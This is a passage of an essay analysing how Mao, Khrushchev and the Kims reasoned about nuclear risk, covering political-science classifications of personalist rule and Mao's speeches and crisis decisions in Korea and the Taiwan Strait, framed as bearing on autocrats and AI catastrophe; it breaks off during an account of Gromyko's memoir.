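# How Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims made decisions about nuclear weapons, and what this suggests about autocrats and AI catastrophe

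## What personalist rule is, and how well the three cases fit

Mao Zedong led the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949 until he died in 1976. Nikita Khrushchev led the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1964, and three generations of the Kim family have led North Korea since 1948. All of these men had unusual personal power over decisions that could have led to nuclear war, though they were not all the same kind of autocrat. The evidence about Mao comes from his speeches and conduct, the evidence about Khrushchev from minutes of leadership meetings, and the evidence about the Kims mostly from published law and what outsiders could observe. How these leaders reasoned bears on how autocrats will treat the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control that advanced AI causes through misuse, through accident or by acting against its operators.

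### One leader, or a group that can say no

Under personalist rule, one person controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and no party, army or cabinet can reliably overrule or remove that person. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) defines it in much the same way, sorting autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. Control lies with a ruling party in a dominant-party dictatorship, a royal family in a monarchy, the officer corps as a body under military rule, and a narrow group around one man in a personalist dictatorship. The paper classes a general as a military ruler only if other officers can constrain him, and otherwise as a personalist dictator.

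The opposite of personalist rule is institutionalised rule, in which other bodies can block, correct or remove the leader. Voters, courts and Congress can check an American president, but institutionalised rule need not be democratic. A Soviet party leader in the 1950s had to answer to perhaps a dozen colleagues on the Presidium, the Communist Party's top decision-making body (called the Politburo before 1952 and after 1966). A system like this, in which a group of senior figures shares decisions and can remove the leader, is a collective leadership.

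Personalism also doesn't simply mean a harsher dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues show that personalist regimes usually score somewhat higher than party regimes on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, finds that personalism varies independently of the usual democracy scores. Personalist regimes have also become more common, rising from 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) reports a rise in personalism within democracies too.

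### How researchers measure it

Geddes and colleagues applied their categories to 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010. Their coders answered factual questions, such as who controlled the security apparatus and whether the dictator had had other officers killed or jailed, rather than judging how dictatorial a country seemed. The drawback is that each regime gets one category, even if it outlasts several leaders. Communist Party rule in China counts as one regime from 1949 onward, so the same category covers both Mao at the height of his power and the more collegial leaders who came later.

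Song and Wright (2018), in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, get round this with an index that can change from year to year. It combines ten yes-or-no questions:

- Two concern appointments: whether the leader came from his predecessor's family or inner circle, and whether high office depends on loyalty to him and goes to his relatives.
- Four concern the party: whether he founded a new one after taking power, whether he picks its executive committee, whether that committee is a rubber stamp or missing altogether, and whether he rules by plebiscite.
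- Four concern armed force: whether he personally controls the security apparatus, promotes officers for loyalty, has set up his own paramilitary force, and has imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial.

A standard technique, principal components analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. Here it captures only 30 percent, so the ten items often vary separately. A leader can control the secret police and still have to bargain with his party. The answers also mostly change in one direction. Once a leader has purged his officers, for example, the answer stays "yes" for the rest of his time in office. The index should therefore be better at measuring the growth of personal power than its decline, so it is a little odd that Song and Wright report a decline in Mao's last years.

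The political scientist Jessica Weeks asks a narrower question, which is whether anyone inside the regime can punish the leader for a failed foreign policy. She also asks whether the people in charge are civilians or soldiers. A civilian leader whom nobody can remove is a "boss", and a military one is a "strongman". A civilian who answers to other civilian elites runs a "machine", and an officer who answers to other officers heads a "junta". Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that the head of a machine has to think about a lost war much as an elected leader does, because he could be removed for it. Her data fit this, since machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

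The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) admired Weeks's book but found gaps. Alexander Downes pointed out that it leaves out civilian governments that fear their army. He also doubted some of its codings. Weeks treats Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser as an unconstrained strongman in 1967, yet on one account Nasser's military chief sent troops into the Sinai that year without consulting him. Hein Goemans objected that a constant regime type cannot explain why the same regime goes to war in one year and not in another. He also argued that colleagues with the power to punish a leader can make him more reckless. If he already expects them to remove him, he may gamble on a foreign success, since defeat can hardly make his position worse. This matters for Khrushchev, whose colleagues did have that power.

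### Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims in the data

Researchers disagree about how to classify Mao, even though they work largely from the same raw information. Geddes's original typology puts Mao's China under single-party rule. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, used the eight of Geddes's questions that concern the leader's own power, gave less weight to the structure of the regime around him, and classed Mao as personalist. Both classifications are defensible, because the party existed throughout Mao's rule but for long stretches could not stop him.

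Song and Wright's yearly index is probably the better guide, because Mao's power changed considerably between 1949 and 1976. They find that his control over the party rose sharply during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign he launched against the party establishment in 1966. At its peak, his score was well above the average for dictatorships. The party then regained some power in the early 1970s. A party congress in 1973 brought back a group of vice-chairmen, which Song and Wright interpret as ending Mao's power to choose a successor alone. Soon after he died, members of the Politburo arrested his wife and her allies.

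Mao shared some of the work of governing before 1966, but China was not ruled by committee. He handed the post of head of state to his deputy Liu Shaoqi in 1959, and other leaders ran much of the daily government after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for crash industrialisation. But the historian Joseph Torigian, in an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), rejects the familiar picture of Mao and Liu as champions of competing policies. In his account, Mao's colleagues struggled to stay on the right side of a suspicious man who kept changing his mind and whose thoughts were hard to guess. An index based on appointments and committees will miss some of this pressure to please Mao.

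Khrushchev is the weakest fit of the three cases. Geddes's typology makes his Soviet Union a single-party regime, Way and Weeks leave him off their list of personalist dictators, and Weeks's book uses him as a case study of a machine. His career also shows that he does not meet the definition of personalist rule, because his colleagues could remove him. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove him. He survived by taking the dispute to the Central Committee, a much larger party body whose members owed him more, and the army helped by flying those members to Moscow. He then drove out his main opponents and added the premiership to his party post in 1958, but in 1964 his colleagues tried again and succeeded.

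The word "machine" may still suggest more order than there was. In *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion*, a study of the power struggles that Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Kim Il Sung fought, Torigian argues that none of these parties really institutionalised the choice of a leader. In his account, contenders won by drawing on prestige, manipulating several decision-making bodies, and using politicised armies and secret police. The struggle of 1957 looks very much like that. It seems fairest to call Khrushchev the dominant figure in a collective leadership with unsettled rules. His colleagues could remove him, but at considerable risk to themselves, and between 1958 and 1962 he had more room to act alone than this description implies.

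North Korea fits best, although it too became personalist only gradually. Soviet occupation forces installed Kim Il Sung over a party and an army made up of rival factions. Song and Wright describe how he dealt with these factions, starting with the military. He dismissed the leading general of the pro-Chinese faction in December 1950, during the Korean War, and controlled the security apparatus by the middle of the decade. In August 1956, months after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, members of two factions tried to replace Kim with a collective leadership, but they failed and he purged nearly all of them. By 1961 the rival factions held less than a tenth of the seats on the party's Central Committee. By 1968 the party simply approved Kim's decisions, and it could not stop him from grooming his son as successor from about 1974.

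The difference between North Korea and China in the data is that personalism fell in China when Mao died but stayed high in North Korea after Kim Jong Il succeeded his father in 1994. Even so, North Korea is not coded "yes" on every item. The Kims never founded a new party, ruled by plebiscite or, in this coding, created a paramilitary force of their own. Geddes and colleagues class the regime as a hybrid of party and personalist rule.

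The yearly data stop in 2010, a year before Kim Jong Un inherited power, so for him there is only expert judgement. In a 2018 interview with *On Wisconsin*, Jessica Weeks called his government "the quintessential boss regime", arguing that nobody at home could criticise him for breaking a promise. Little in the public record contradicts her view, but outsiders know little about North Korea's internal politics and would find it hard to detect an informal constraint on Kim.

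### Dates, arsenals and three nuclear terms

The leaders also differed in the weapons they had. The warhead figures below are rough outside estimates, and those for North Korea are especially uncertain because analysts infer them from how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country may have produced.

| Leader | In power | State's first nuclear test | Rough arsenal at the main crises |
|---|---|---|---|
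| Mao Zedong | 1949–1976 | October 1964 | None in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958; perhaps 50 warheads in the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union |
| Nikita Khrushchev | 1953–1964 | August 1949, under Stalin | About 2,500 warheads in the Berlin crisis of 1961; about 3,300 in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Kim Il Sung | 1948–1994 | None in his lifetime | None in 1968; possibly material for one or two bombs by 1994 |
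| Kim Jong Il | 1994–2011 | October 2006 | Probably fewer than ten warheads |
| Kim Jong Un | From 2011 | Already tested | Perhaps 10 to 20 warheads in 2017, with some US estimates far higher; around 50 by 2025 |

The Soviet totals make Khrushchev's position look stronger than it was. The United States had more than 25,000 warheads in 1962, and only a few dozen Soviet missiles could reach American cities from Soviet soil.

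Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. A state with ten bombs can deter one with thousands, as long as the stronger side believes that at least one of the ten would land on its capital.

That depends on some of the ten surviving until their owner can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides it, because the submarine could still fire after an enemy had destroyed every airfield and launch site on land. A few missiles at known sites may not provide it. A leader who has only those has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before he loses them.

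Brinkmanship means raising the shared risk of war to make the other side give way first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can step onto the loose ground near the edge, where either might slip and pull both over, and wait for the other to concede. They could fall even though neither wants to, so a leader's fear of war does not by itself show that he was acting safely.

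### What a handful of crises can prove

Five leaders in three states are a small, non-random sample. Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims are famous largely because they frightened people. Historians have much less to write about an autocrat who declined to run a nuclear risk, so the well-known cases probably overstate how much risk autocrats accept. All three states were also communist. Alex Weisiger, reviewing Weeks's book alongside Reiter and colleagues, raised the possibility that communist ideology explains some of what Weeks attributes to regime type, and three communist cases cannot settle that.

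They also cannot easily separate the effects of personalist rule from those of the leader's personality. Way and Weeks note that leaders with extreme personalities often build personalist regimes on purpose. If such a leader takes nuclear risks, the reason may be the missing constraints or the temperament that made him remove them.

Because no nuclear war happened, we cannot compare decisions that led to one with decisions that did not. The clean record does not prove that these leaders were careful enough. Suppose there were ten serious crises, each with the same independent chance *p* of ending in nuclear war. The chance of seeing no war at all is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 26 percent. Ten escapes are therefore compatible with a danger of roughly one in four in each crisis, and also with a danger close to zero. Real crises are neither identical nor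 independent, since leaders learn from the last one, and this makes the count even less informative. Evidence about the level of risk has to come from inside the crises: what the leader believed, what he ordered, who could have stopped him, and how close he came to losing control of events.

The effect of Mao's power is hard to isolate by comparing his decisions over time, even though the leader is the same, because other conditions changed too. Between the crises of 1958 and 1969, he gained a nuclear arsenal, after China's first test in 1964, and more control over the party, which peaked after 1966. His main opponent also changed from the United States to the Soviet Union. If he behaved differently in 1969, any of these three changes could be the cause.

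## What Mao said about nuclear war and its casualties

Between 1946 and 1965 Mao talked about nuclear war to American journalists, foreign leaders, fellow communists and his own party. He called the atom bomb a paper tiger, told an ambassador that blowing up the earth would hardly matter to the universe, and told a meeting of communist leaders that mankind could lose half its population and recover. China had no nuclear weapons when he made these remarks, and they earned him a reputation for not caring whether hundreds of millions of people died. That reputation may be deserved, but the full texts are less simple than the famous quotations, and interpreting each remark requires knowing whom he was addressing and who wrote down what he said.

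### From the paper tiger to the end of the earth, 1946–1955

In August 1946, during the civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, the American journalist Anna Louise Strong interviewed Mao in Yan'an, the communist base in north-west China. Strong, who sympathised with the communists, asked him what would happen if the United States used the atom bomb, perhaps against the Soviet Union. Mao replied that the bomb was "a paper tiger which the U.S. reactionaries use to scare people" (*Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong*, 1946). He then added, in a remark that is rarely quoted, that it was of course "a weapon of mass slaughter". He also called the tsar, Hitler and Chiang paper tigers, by which he meant enemies who looked strong but would lose in the long run because the people were against them. He was making a claim about who wins wars, which left open how many people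 would die in them.

It was also good for morale. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *China is Where I Wanted to Stay Forever* (2022) how the party had its members study the interview, which Strong published in a New York monthly in April 1947. When she left Yan'an early that year, Mao went further and told her that the atomic bomb was "finished" and that only childish people believed the talk of atomic war. Frederick Gruin, who covered China for *Time*, reported this to his readers as a joke.

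Mao's most careful discussion of nuclear war and its casualties was in private, with the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru in Beijing on 23 October 1954. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has both governments' minutes in English, the Chinese as *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954) and the Indian as *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (1954). They record the same argument in different words.

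Mao argued that the First World War had given the Bolsheviks the chance to take power, and that the Second had weakened Japan and the European empires so much that China, India and others could stand up. He therefore expected a third to cause revolutions in most of the world and gain the United States nothing. He didn't think nuclear weapons changed this. Swords had killed a few people, guns had killed more, and atomic bombs would kill more again, but he saw no difference except the number of casualties. He expected a third world war to kill hundreds of millions of people, and concluded that nobody should fight one.

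Nehru raised two objections. First, he pointed out that Mao's argument about the good results of wars implies that we should welcome one when it comes, even if we ought to avoid it. Second, he thought Mao was wrong about the weapons. Nehru, who was in charge of India's atomic research, expected a nuclear war to destroy both sides' administrative, military and industrial centres within weeks. It would also kill the highly trained people needed for recovery, so the survivors would have to start from scratch. There might be no organised government left to make peace, so the fighting could continue, and the survivors might become more brutal. He admitted that this was guesswork and that China and India might suffer less than industrialised countries.

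Mao conceded that the weapons differed in quality and that a period of chaos was possible, and explained that he had only been talking about how wars end. But he would not accept that governments might disappear for good. In the Chinese minutes he says that "when one government is destroyed, another will come into being". He then repeated that it was best not to fight, because a war would halt the Five-Year Plan.

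Near the end, Nehru said he worried that future inventions, such as death rays or a fighting machine developed from the machines that could already play chess, might give a small group enormous destructive power. Mao replied that the owner of death rays would be afraid of the weapon, afraid that others had it, and probably afraid of revolution as well.

Three months later, in January 1955, during a crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan, Mao received the credentials of the first Finnish envoy, Carl-Johan Sundström. According to the main points of their conversation, published as Mao's *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955), he said that China did not want war but would strike back if anyone invaded. He said the Americans could not annihilate the Chinese nation with their "small stack of atom bombs", and that even if their bombs blew up the whole earth,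 which might matter within the solar system, it "would hardly mean anything to the universe as a whole".

Taken literally, this contradicts what he had just said, since the Chinese nation would not survive the end of the earth. It is better understood as a boast. If Mao wanted other governments to hear that threats would not work, an ambassador was a good person to tell. Mao then predicted that a third world war would finish off the ruling classes of the United States and Britain, after which somebody could set up a "people's united nations", maybe in Shanghai.

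### The Moscow speech of November 1957

Mao made his best-known remarks on nuclear war in Moscow on 18 November 1957, at a conference of leaders from more than sixty communist parties. The Soviet Union had just launched the first two satellites, and Mao was in high spirits. He spent much of the first half of the speech on ten pieces of evidence that the "East wind" of socialism was now stronger than the "West wind" of imperialism, and most of the second half on unity among communists. Only a few paragraphs are about nuclear war.

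Mao's 1957 speech survives in more than one version. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) is the historian Sergey Radchenko's English translation of the Russian translation in the Soviet archives, which a Moscow publisher printed in 2013. *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957) is the version Mao edited for publication.

In the Russian record, Mao began the passage by asking for peace. He said the communist countries should use every means to get fifteen years of it, by which time the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States, China would have overtaken Britain, and nobody would dare to attack them. But the other side was playing with atomic and hydrogen bombs, he said, so they also had to consider the worst case, which his party's Politburo had discussed several times. He said China had only grenades, though its "elder brother", the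 Soviet Union, had the bomb.

He then guessed that perhaps a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or 900 million, would die, and he thought even this was too low if the bombs really fell. He called the prospect "very scary", but immediately added that it "would not be that bad even if it were a half". His reason was that "we did not want it, and they are imposing a war on us". This is an odd reason, because the deaths would be just as bad whoever started the war. Possibly he meant that communists would not be to blame. He went on to say that the entire world would suffer. But he had told Nehru that imperialism would be gone, the surviving half of mankind would all live under socialism, and the population would grow back in fifty or a hundred years.

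His edited version differs in ways that affect the meaning:

| Subject | Russian record | Version Mao edited |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect of mass death | "very scary" | No such phrase |
| Losing half of mankind | "would not be that bad" | No such phrase; half would die "if the worst came to the worst" |
| Nehru | Named, and "more pessimistic than I" | "A foreign statesman" who thinks that all of mankind would die |
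| Time needed to regrow | Fifty or a hundred years | "A number of years" |
| Wish for peace | Fifteen years of it | Fifteen years of it, plus "we desire peace" |
| Fearing war every day | There is "nothing bad for us" in it | Useless, since war may come anyway |

Mao's version leaves out both the fear and the indifference. If he had only wanted to look more humane, he would have kept "very scary". His version argues, less emotionally, that war would probably not break out and that socialism would survive if it did.

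In the last line of the table, the two versions are nearly opposite in meaning about fearing war, most likely because the interpreter misunderstood a rhetorical question. If so, he may also have chosen the words "very scary" and "not that bad" in the Russian text himself. The Russian text better reflects what Mao's Soviet hosts heard, while the edited text better reflects what he wanted readers to remember. Neither is a reliable record of his exact words in Chinese. But the argument has the same structure in both: the enemy starts the war, up to half of mankind dies, imperialism disappears and the population recovers.

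### Growing back from half

Mao's arithmetic was correct. If half of 2.7 billion people died, the remaining 1.35 billion would have to double to restore the population. That would take 50 years at a growth rate of about 1.4 percent a year, or 100 years at about 0.7 percent. In the late 1950s the world's population was growing by nearly 2 percent a year, and at that rate it would recover in less than 50 years.

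But population growth in the 1950s depended on the things that Nehru expected a nuclear war to destroy. Death rates were falling because of vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, and because governments, railways and ports could get food to hungry people. If the survivors took 25 years to rebuild all this, and their numbers stayed level until then, they would have to grow by 2.8 percent a year afterward to meet the fifty-year deadline. If hunger and disease also killed a quarter of them after the war, they would have to grow by about 4 percent a year, roughly the fastest any country has grown through births alone. Under these assumptions, the population could still recover within a hundred years, but not if the chaos lasted for generations.

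Mao's calculation also assumed that people are replaceable. Even if the world's population had returned to 2.7 billion by 2007, that would have done nothing for the 1.35 billion people who had died fifty years earlier.

### The party congress and the "300 million"

Mao spoke about nuclear war again on 17 May 1958, at a congress of the Chinese Communist Party. The speech survives because Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, printed it in a 1968 collection of his unpublished talks. *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung, Volume VIII* (2020) includes an English version, and its editors checked its documents against that collection. In a section headed "Preparation for the Final Disaster", Mao told the delegates to prepare for droughts, floods, a split in the party and nuclear war. He thought peace was more likely than war, and more likely than before.

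Mao said that if war came anyway, his listeners should not be alarmed. It would "merely mean getting people killed", which they had all seen before. He said nobody could know how many would die, but at best half the population might be left, and the second-best outcome might leave a third. If 900 million people were left out of 2.9 billion, he said, a few five-year plans would be enough to eliminate capitalism and secure permanent peace, which was "not a bad thing".

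Six months earlier, in Moscow, Mao had put the number of dead at 900 million. Now he used the same figure for the survivors, which meant 2 billion dead. His estimate of the dead had more than doubled but his conclusion had hardly changed, so it's difficult to believe that the conclusion ever depended on the estimate.

He supported this claim with Chinese history. He said China had 50 million people under Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, fell to 10 million by the time of the Three Kingdoms, and did not reach 50 million again until the Tang emperor Xuanzong. Old Chinese population figures are doubtful, because a collapsing state fails to count many of the people who survive. But even if we accept these figures, they weaken his case, because the recovery took about five hundred years, from the Three Kingdoms in the third century to Xuanzong's reign in the eighth. That is much closer to what Nehru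 feared than to the fifty or hundred years Mao had promised in Moscow.

Mao's most quoted line about nuclear war is second-hand. In 1957 he supposedly told a Yugoslav visitor that China would still have plenty of people if atomic bombs killed 300 million of them. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) repeats the story and adds that he had never said such a thing in public. The American journalist Edgar Snow had heard a different version, in which all the Europeans died and China had 300 million people left. Because the 300 million are the dead in one version and the survivors in the other, the exact words have little value as evidence. But China had about 600 million people, so half of them survive in both versions, and the Yugoslav may have been remembering Mao's usual argument.

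Snow asked Mao about the remark in January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test. In Snow's *South Of The Mountains To North Of The Seas* (1965), which mostly paraphrases him, Mao does not remember making it but says he might have. He said that "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech and that of course the bomb could kill people. He had read that mice, birds and trees were thriving on Bikini, where the Americans had tested their bombs, and said that for them the bomb really was a paper tiger. "Possibly for man himself it was different," he added. He also told Snow that China did not want many bombs, and it built only a small arsenal.

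### Four ways to read him

Perhaps Mao did not mind the deaths. The best evidence for this is the congress speech, because he was talking to his own side and had no enemy present to impress. The evidence against it is that he kept saying he wanted peace, but the reasons he gave were nearly always the Five-Year Plan, steel production and the growing strength of the socialist camp, and seldom the deaths themselves. The texts therefore fit a man who preferred to avoid nuclear war, rather than one who hoped for it, but who gave the lives lost very little weight beside the revolution.

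Mao may instead have been bluffing. A state without the bomb has good reason to convince a state that has it that nuclear threats are useless. Stalin did the same in September 1946, a few weeks after Mao's talk with Strong, when he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. The Soviet Union had no bomb at the time, and Stalin had been running a crash programme to build one for the past year. Mao didn't mean his contempt for the weapon literally either. He told Nehru in 1954 that China had begun atomic research and was short of money for a bomb.

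Bluffing explains the remarks to Strong and the Finnish envoy well, and it fits the milder tone Mao took with Snow once China had tested its own bomb. It explains the congress speech less well, although party members who might have to face American threats needed courage too. It also doesn't explain the casualty figures. Stalin dismissed the bomb when he spoke to Werth without suggesting that losing half of mankind would be bearable, and Mao could have done the same.

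Mao may also have been competing for influence over the communist bloc. The 1961 article *The 1957 Moscow Conference and the Sino-Soviet Dispute* argues that the Soviet Union's missile and satellite successes sped up its conflict with China over strategy. In Moscow, Mao was urging parties still in awe of American power to be bolder, which could make him look like a leader. But in the same speech he insisted that the bloc needed a head and that it was the Soviet Union. He was probably trying to push Khrushchev towards a harder line rather than replace him. Rivalry with Moscow also cannot explain what Mao said to Nehru three years earlier, when China and the Soviet Union were close allies.

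Mao's speeches about nuclear war contain very little planning, although he would probably have said that he was planning for the worst, and he used almost those words in Moscow. He says nothing about shelters, food stocks or how a government would keep working after an attack. He had also ruled out the worst case that Nehru described, in which no government survives to start rebuilding, so the worst he considered was a disaster that he had already decided China could live with. His rule was to despise the enemy strategically and take him seriously tactically. If the speeches reflect the strategic half of that rule, evidence of his caution has to be looked for elsewhere.

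Mao may have both believed what he said about nuclear war and found it useful to say, so no single reading fits all the texts. Repetition helps a little in judging what he believed. He made the same basic claim, that enough people would survive and that the revolution would gain, to an Indian prime minister in private, to foreign communists and to his own party. These audiences wanted to hear different things, so he probably believed it. His statements are much weaker evidence of what he would have done with American bombers on the way, because it was easy to sound brave about a war he thought unlikely.

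They reveal more about how he treated objections. Nehru had warned him that government and industry might collapse. In the edited Moscow speech, and again with Snow in 1965, Mao said Nehru had claimed that everyone would die, which is much easier to answer. Neither set of minutes contains that claim; the closest Nehru came was his remark about imaginary death rays. Mao may have misremembered. In the congress speech, he also mentioned a Chinese colleague who disagreed when he said that modern weapons were less powerful than the swords of ancient China, but he did not give the colleague's reasons.

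## What Mao did when nuclear war was possible

Mao fought the United States in Korea, twice shelled islands that the Americans might have defended with nuclear weapons, and in 1969 fought the Soviet Union on China's northern border. China had no bomb in the first three crises and only a small arsenal in the last. Mao risked nothing by telling an audience that mankind could survive the loss of half its people. In a crisis he had to give orders, which show what he would give up to avoid a nuclear attack and whether anybody argued with him. He was often reckless about starting or joining a fight, but surprisingly careful about how his forces fought it.

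### Korea, 1950

In May 1950, when the North Koreans raised their plan to invade the South, Mao asked Moscow to confirm that Stalin had really agreed, because he feared provoking the United States. By August he was arguing that an American victory would threaten China, and in October American troops were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The United States had 299 nuclear warheads that year, according to *China versus the United States*, a study of how China behaved under the American nuclear monopoly. China had a new and very weak air force and could not reach American territory.

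Many of Mao's senior colleagues doubted that China should fight. Marshal Lin Biao, one of his best generals, warned the Central Military Commission on 6 October that the Americans might attack China with atomic bombs and a large air offensive. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020) recounts that Lin also refused to command the troops. Mao told the doubters that if the Americans used atomic bombs, China would respond with hand grenades. Peng Dehuai supported Mao and took command, arguing that an American army on the border could find an excuse to invade at any time.

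Mao wavered more than the remark about hand grenades suggests. On 2 October he drafted a telegram promising Stalin troops but did not send it, and instead told the Soviet ambassador that intervening might have "extremely serious consequences". The Politburo decided on 5 October to send troops if the Soviet Union helped. On 12 October, after hearing that Stalin had backed away from providing air cover, Mao halted the army. The Politburo decided the next day to fight anyway, and the troops crossed into Korea on 19 October.

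By then Stalin had offered half of what Mao wanted. Soviet aircraft would protect Chinese territory but would not fly over Korea for at least two months. Mao had told his premier, Zhou Enlai, that China needed air cover over Beijing, Shanghai and other cities to be free of the fear of "comprehensive bombing". He was therefore much more willing to send soldiers into battle without air cover than to leave the cities without it. *China versus the United States* takes this as evidence that he feared a nuclear attack, since Soviet planes over Shanghai could not help troops in Korea. It is good evidence that he feared bombing, but he need not have feared only nuclear weapons, since American planes had burned down much of urban Japan with ordinary bombs in 1945.

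Mao also tried to keep the war inside Korea. He called his soldiers volunteers and did not declare war. At first he planned to attack only South Korean units, hoping the Americans would then stop advancing. Later, his air force stayed north of the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, while American forces stayed south of the Yalu River. His government moved machinery and raw materials inland from the coast, and in 1952 it sent nuclear specialists to help the troops prepare for an atomic attack.

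But Mao kept attacking after China was safe. On 25 November his army began an offensive designed to inflict heavy losses on the Americans, and within days President Truman said publicly that the US was actively considering using nuclear weapons. In December Peng wanted to rest his exhausted men, but Mao ordered him across the 38th parallel. By then the Americans were far from the Chinese border, so it is hard to explain this order as self-defence.

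*Understanding China's Perceptions and Strategy Toward Nuclear Weapons* (Morris and Sood, 2024) reports that most Chinese scholars regard American nuclear threats during the war as a complete failure. The threats did not keep China out, but they may have affected how it fought. Lin's objection shows that the danger was part of the debate in Beijing.

### The islands off Taiwan

After losing the civil war, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan and some small islands close to the Chinese coast. One of these, Jinmen, is less than two miles from the mainland. Mao began shelling it in September 1954, mainly to prevent a defence treaty between Taiwan and the United States. They signed one in December anyway. On 18 January 1955 his forces captured a smaller island, Yijiangshan, killing 567 Nationalist soldiers. Ten days later he told the Finnish envoy that blowing up the earth would hardly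 matter to the universe.

His orders in those weeks were much more cautious than that. He delayed the attack on Yijiangshan because the US Navy was holding manoeuvres in the area. He barred Chinese pilots from engaging American aircraft, even in Chinese airspace, unless the Americans attacked them directly. When American ships came to evacuate Nationalist troops from the nearby Dachen islands, Chinese commanders asked for permission to strike, and Mao told them to let the enemy leave.

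American leaders did not understand how limited Mao's aims were. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* uses Chinese and Soviet records to argue that Mao never intended to invade Taiwan in these years. President Eisenhower's government thought he might, and prepared to stop him with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff chose targets, and Eisenhower obtained Chiang's consent. Thomas Schelling thought nuclear war was more likely then than during the Cuban missile crisis. If Schelling was right, Mao's restraint protected China less than Mao probably supposed, because it only helped if the Americans noticed it.

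Historians disagree about whether the American threats worked. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* calls them unnecessary. *China versus the United States* cites the historian Shu Guang Zhang, who thinks Beijing would have tried to take Jinmen and the other offshore islands if it had not feared a nuclear attack. Both could be right, since the threats could have saved Jinmen even if Beijing was not planning to invade Taiwan.

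Mao had less reason to start the 1958 crisis. He worried that Taiwan was drifting towards permanent separation, and he wanted to punish the Americans for helping it. He also thought international tension would make the Chinese people work harder for the Great Leap Forward. He postponed the attack in July after a sleepless night, and his forces began shelling Jinmen on 23 August.

Wu Lengxi, who edited the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, attended several of the leadership's meetings on the crisis, and the Cold War International History Project published his memoir in English. In Wu's account, Mao called the bombardment a probe to find out whether the United States would defend the islands. Mao had just predicted to his colleagues that there would be no world war, but he told Wu that the newspapers should keep warning of one. A month earlier, according to *The Secret Negotiations of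 N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov 2024), he had told the Soviet ambassador that a world war would break out in seven years. He cannot have believed both forecasts, and he more likely believed the one he gave his colleagues.

In September, American warships began escorting Nationalist supply ships to Jinmen. Mao ordered his gunners to fire only on the Nationalist ships, and not to fire back at the Americans without an order. The commander, Ye Fei, asked for clarification three times, and Mao did not change his mind. He was ready to let his men come under fire without firing back rather than risk a fight with a country that had nuclear weapons.

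It was still dangerous. Artillery often misses, and Chinese leaders knew they might kill Americans by accident. The United States moved six of its twelve aircraft carriers to the area, by Mao's count. Wu recalled him saying in October that hand grenades were good enough for Chiang's troops on Jinmen, but that it was not a good idea to use them against Americans, who had nuclear weapons. Mao gave up on capturing the islands and decided to leave them in Chiang's hands, as a "noose" that he could tighten whenever he wanted tension.

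After that, he shelled Jinmen only on odd-numbered days. He wrote a radio message for the people there, reminding them that 3 November was an odd-numbered day and telling them to "be careful". The same day he suggested firing at least 10,000 shells on the 3rd, partly to help the Democrats in the coming American elections. He had concluded by then that the Americans did not want a war, but his actions still suggest that he was not afraid of one.

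In Wu's account of the shelling, only Zhang Zhizhong, a former Nationalist general, disagrees with Mao, and he wanted Mao to seize Jinmen while he had the chance. Wu was a loyal official writing for publication in Beijing, so he may have left out other arguments. But the requests that Mao refused in 1955 also came from people who wanted to go further. In both crises the restraint seems to have come from Mao himself, which was lucky, because by 1958 few of his colleagues would have dared to restrain him.

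### Gromyko's story

The former Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described a far more reckless Mao in his memoirs thirty years later. Gromyko had gone to Beijing in September 1958 to find out what the Chinese were doing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Mao Reportedly Sought to A-Bomb U.S. Troops*, he wrote that Mao proposed retreating into the Chinese interior and drawing American troops in after him. The Soviet Union would then "catch them with all its means". Gromyko said he told Mao that Moscow could not agree. Time's *Tales from the Brother Grim* adds that Mao thought the American invasion might follow an American nuclear attack, and calls Mao's phrase "an apparent reference to nuclear arms".

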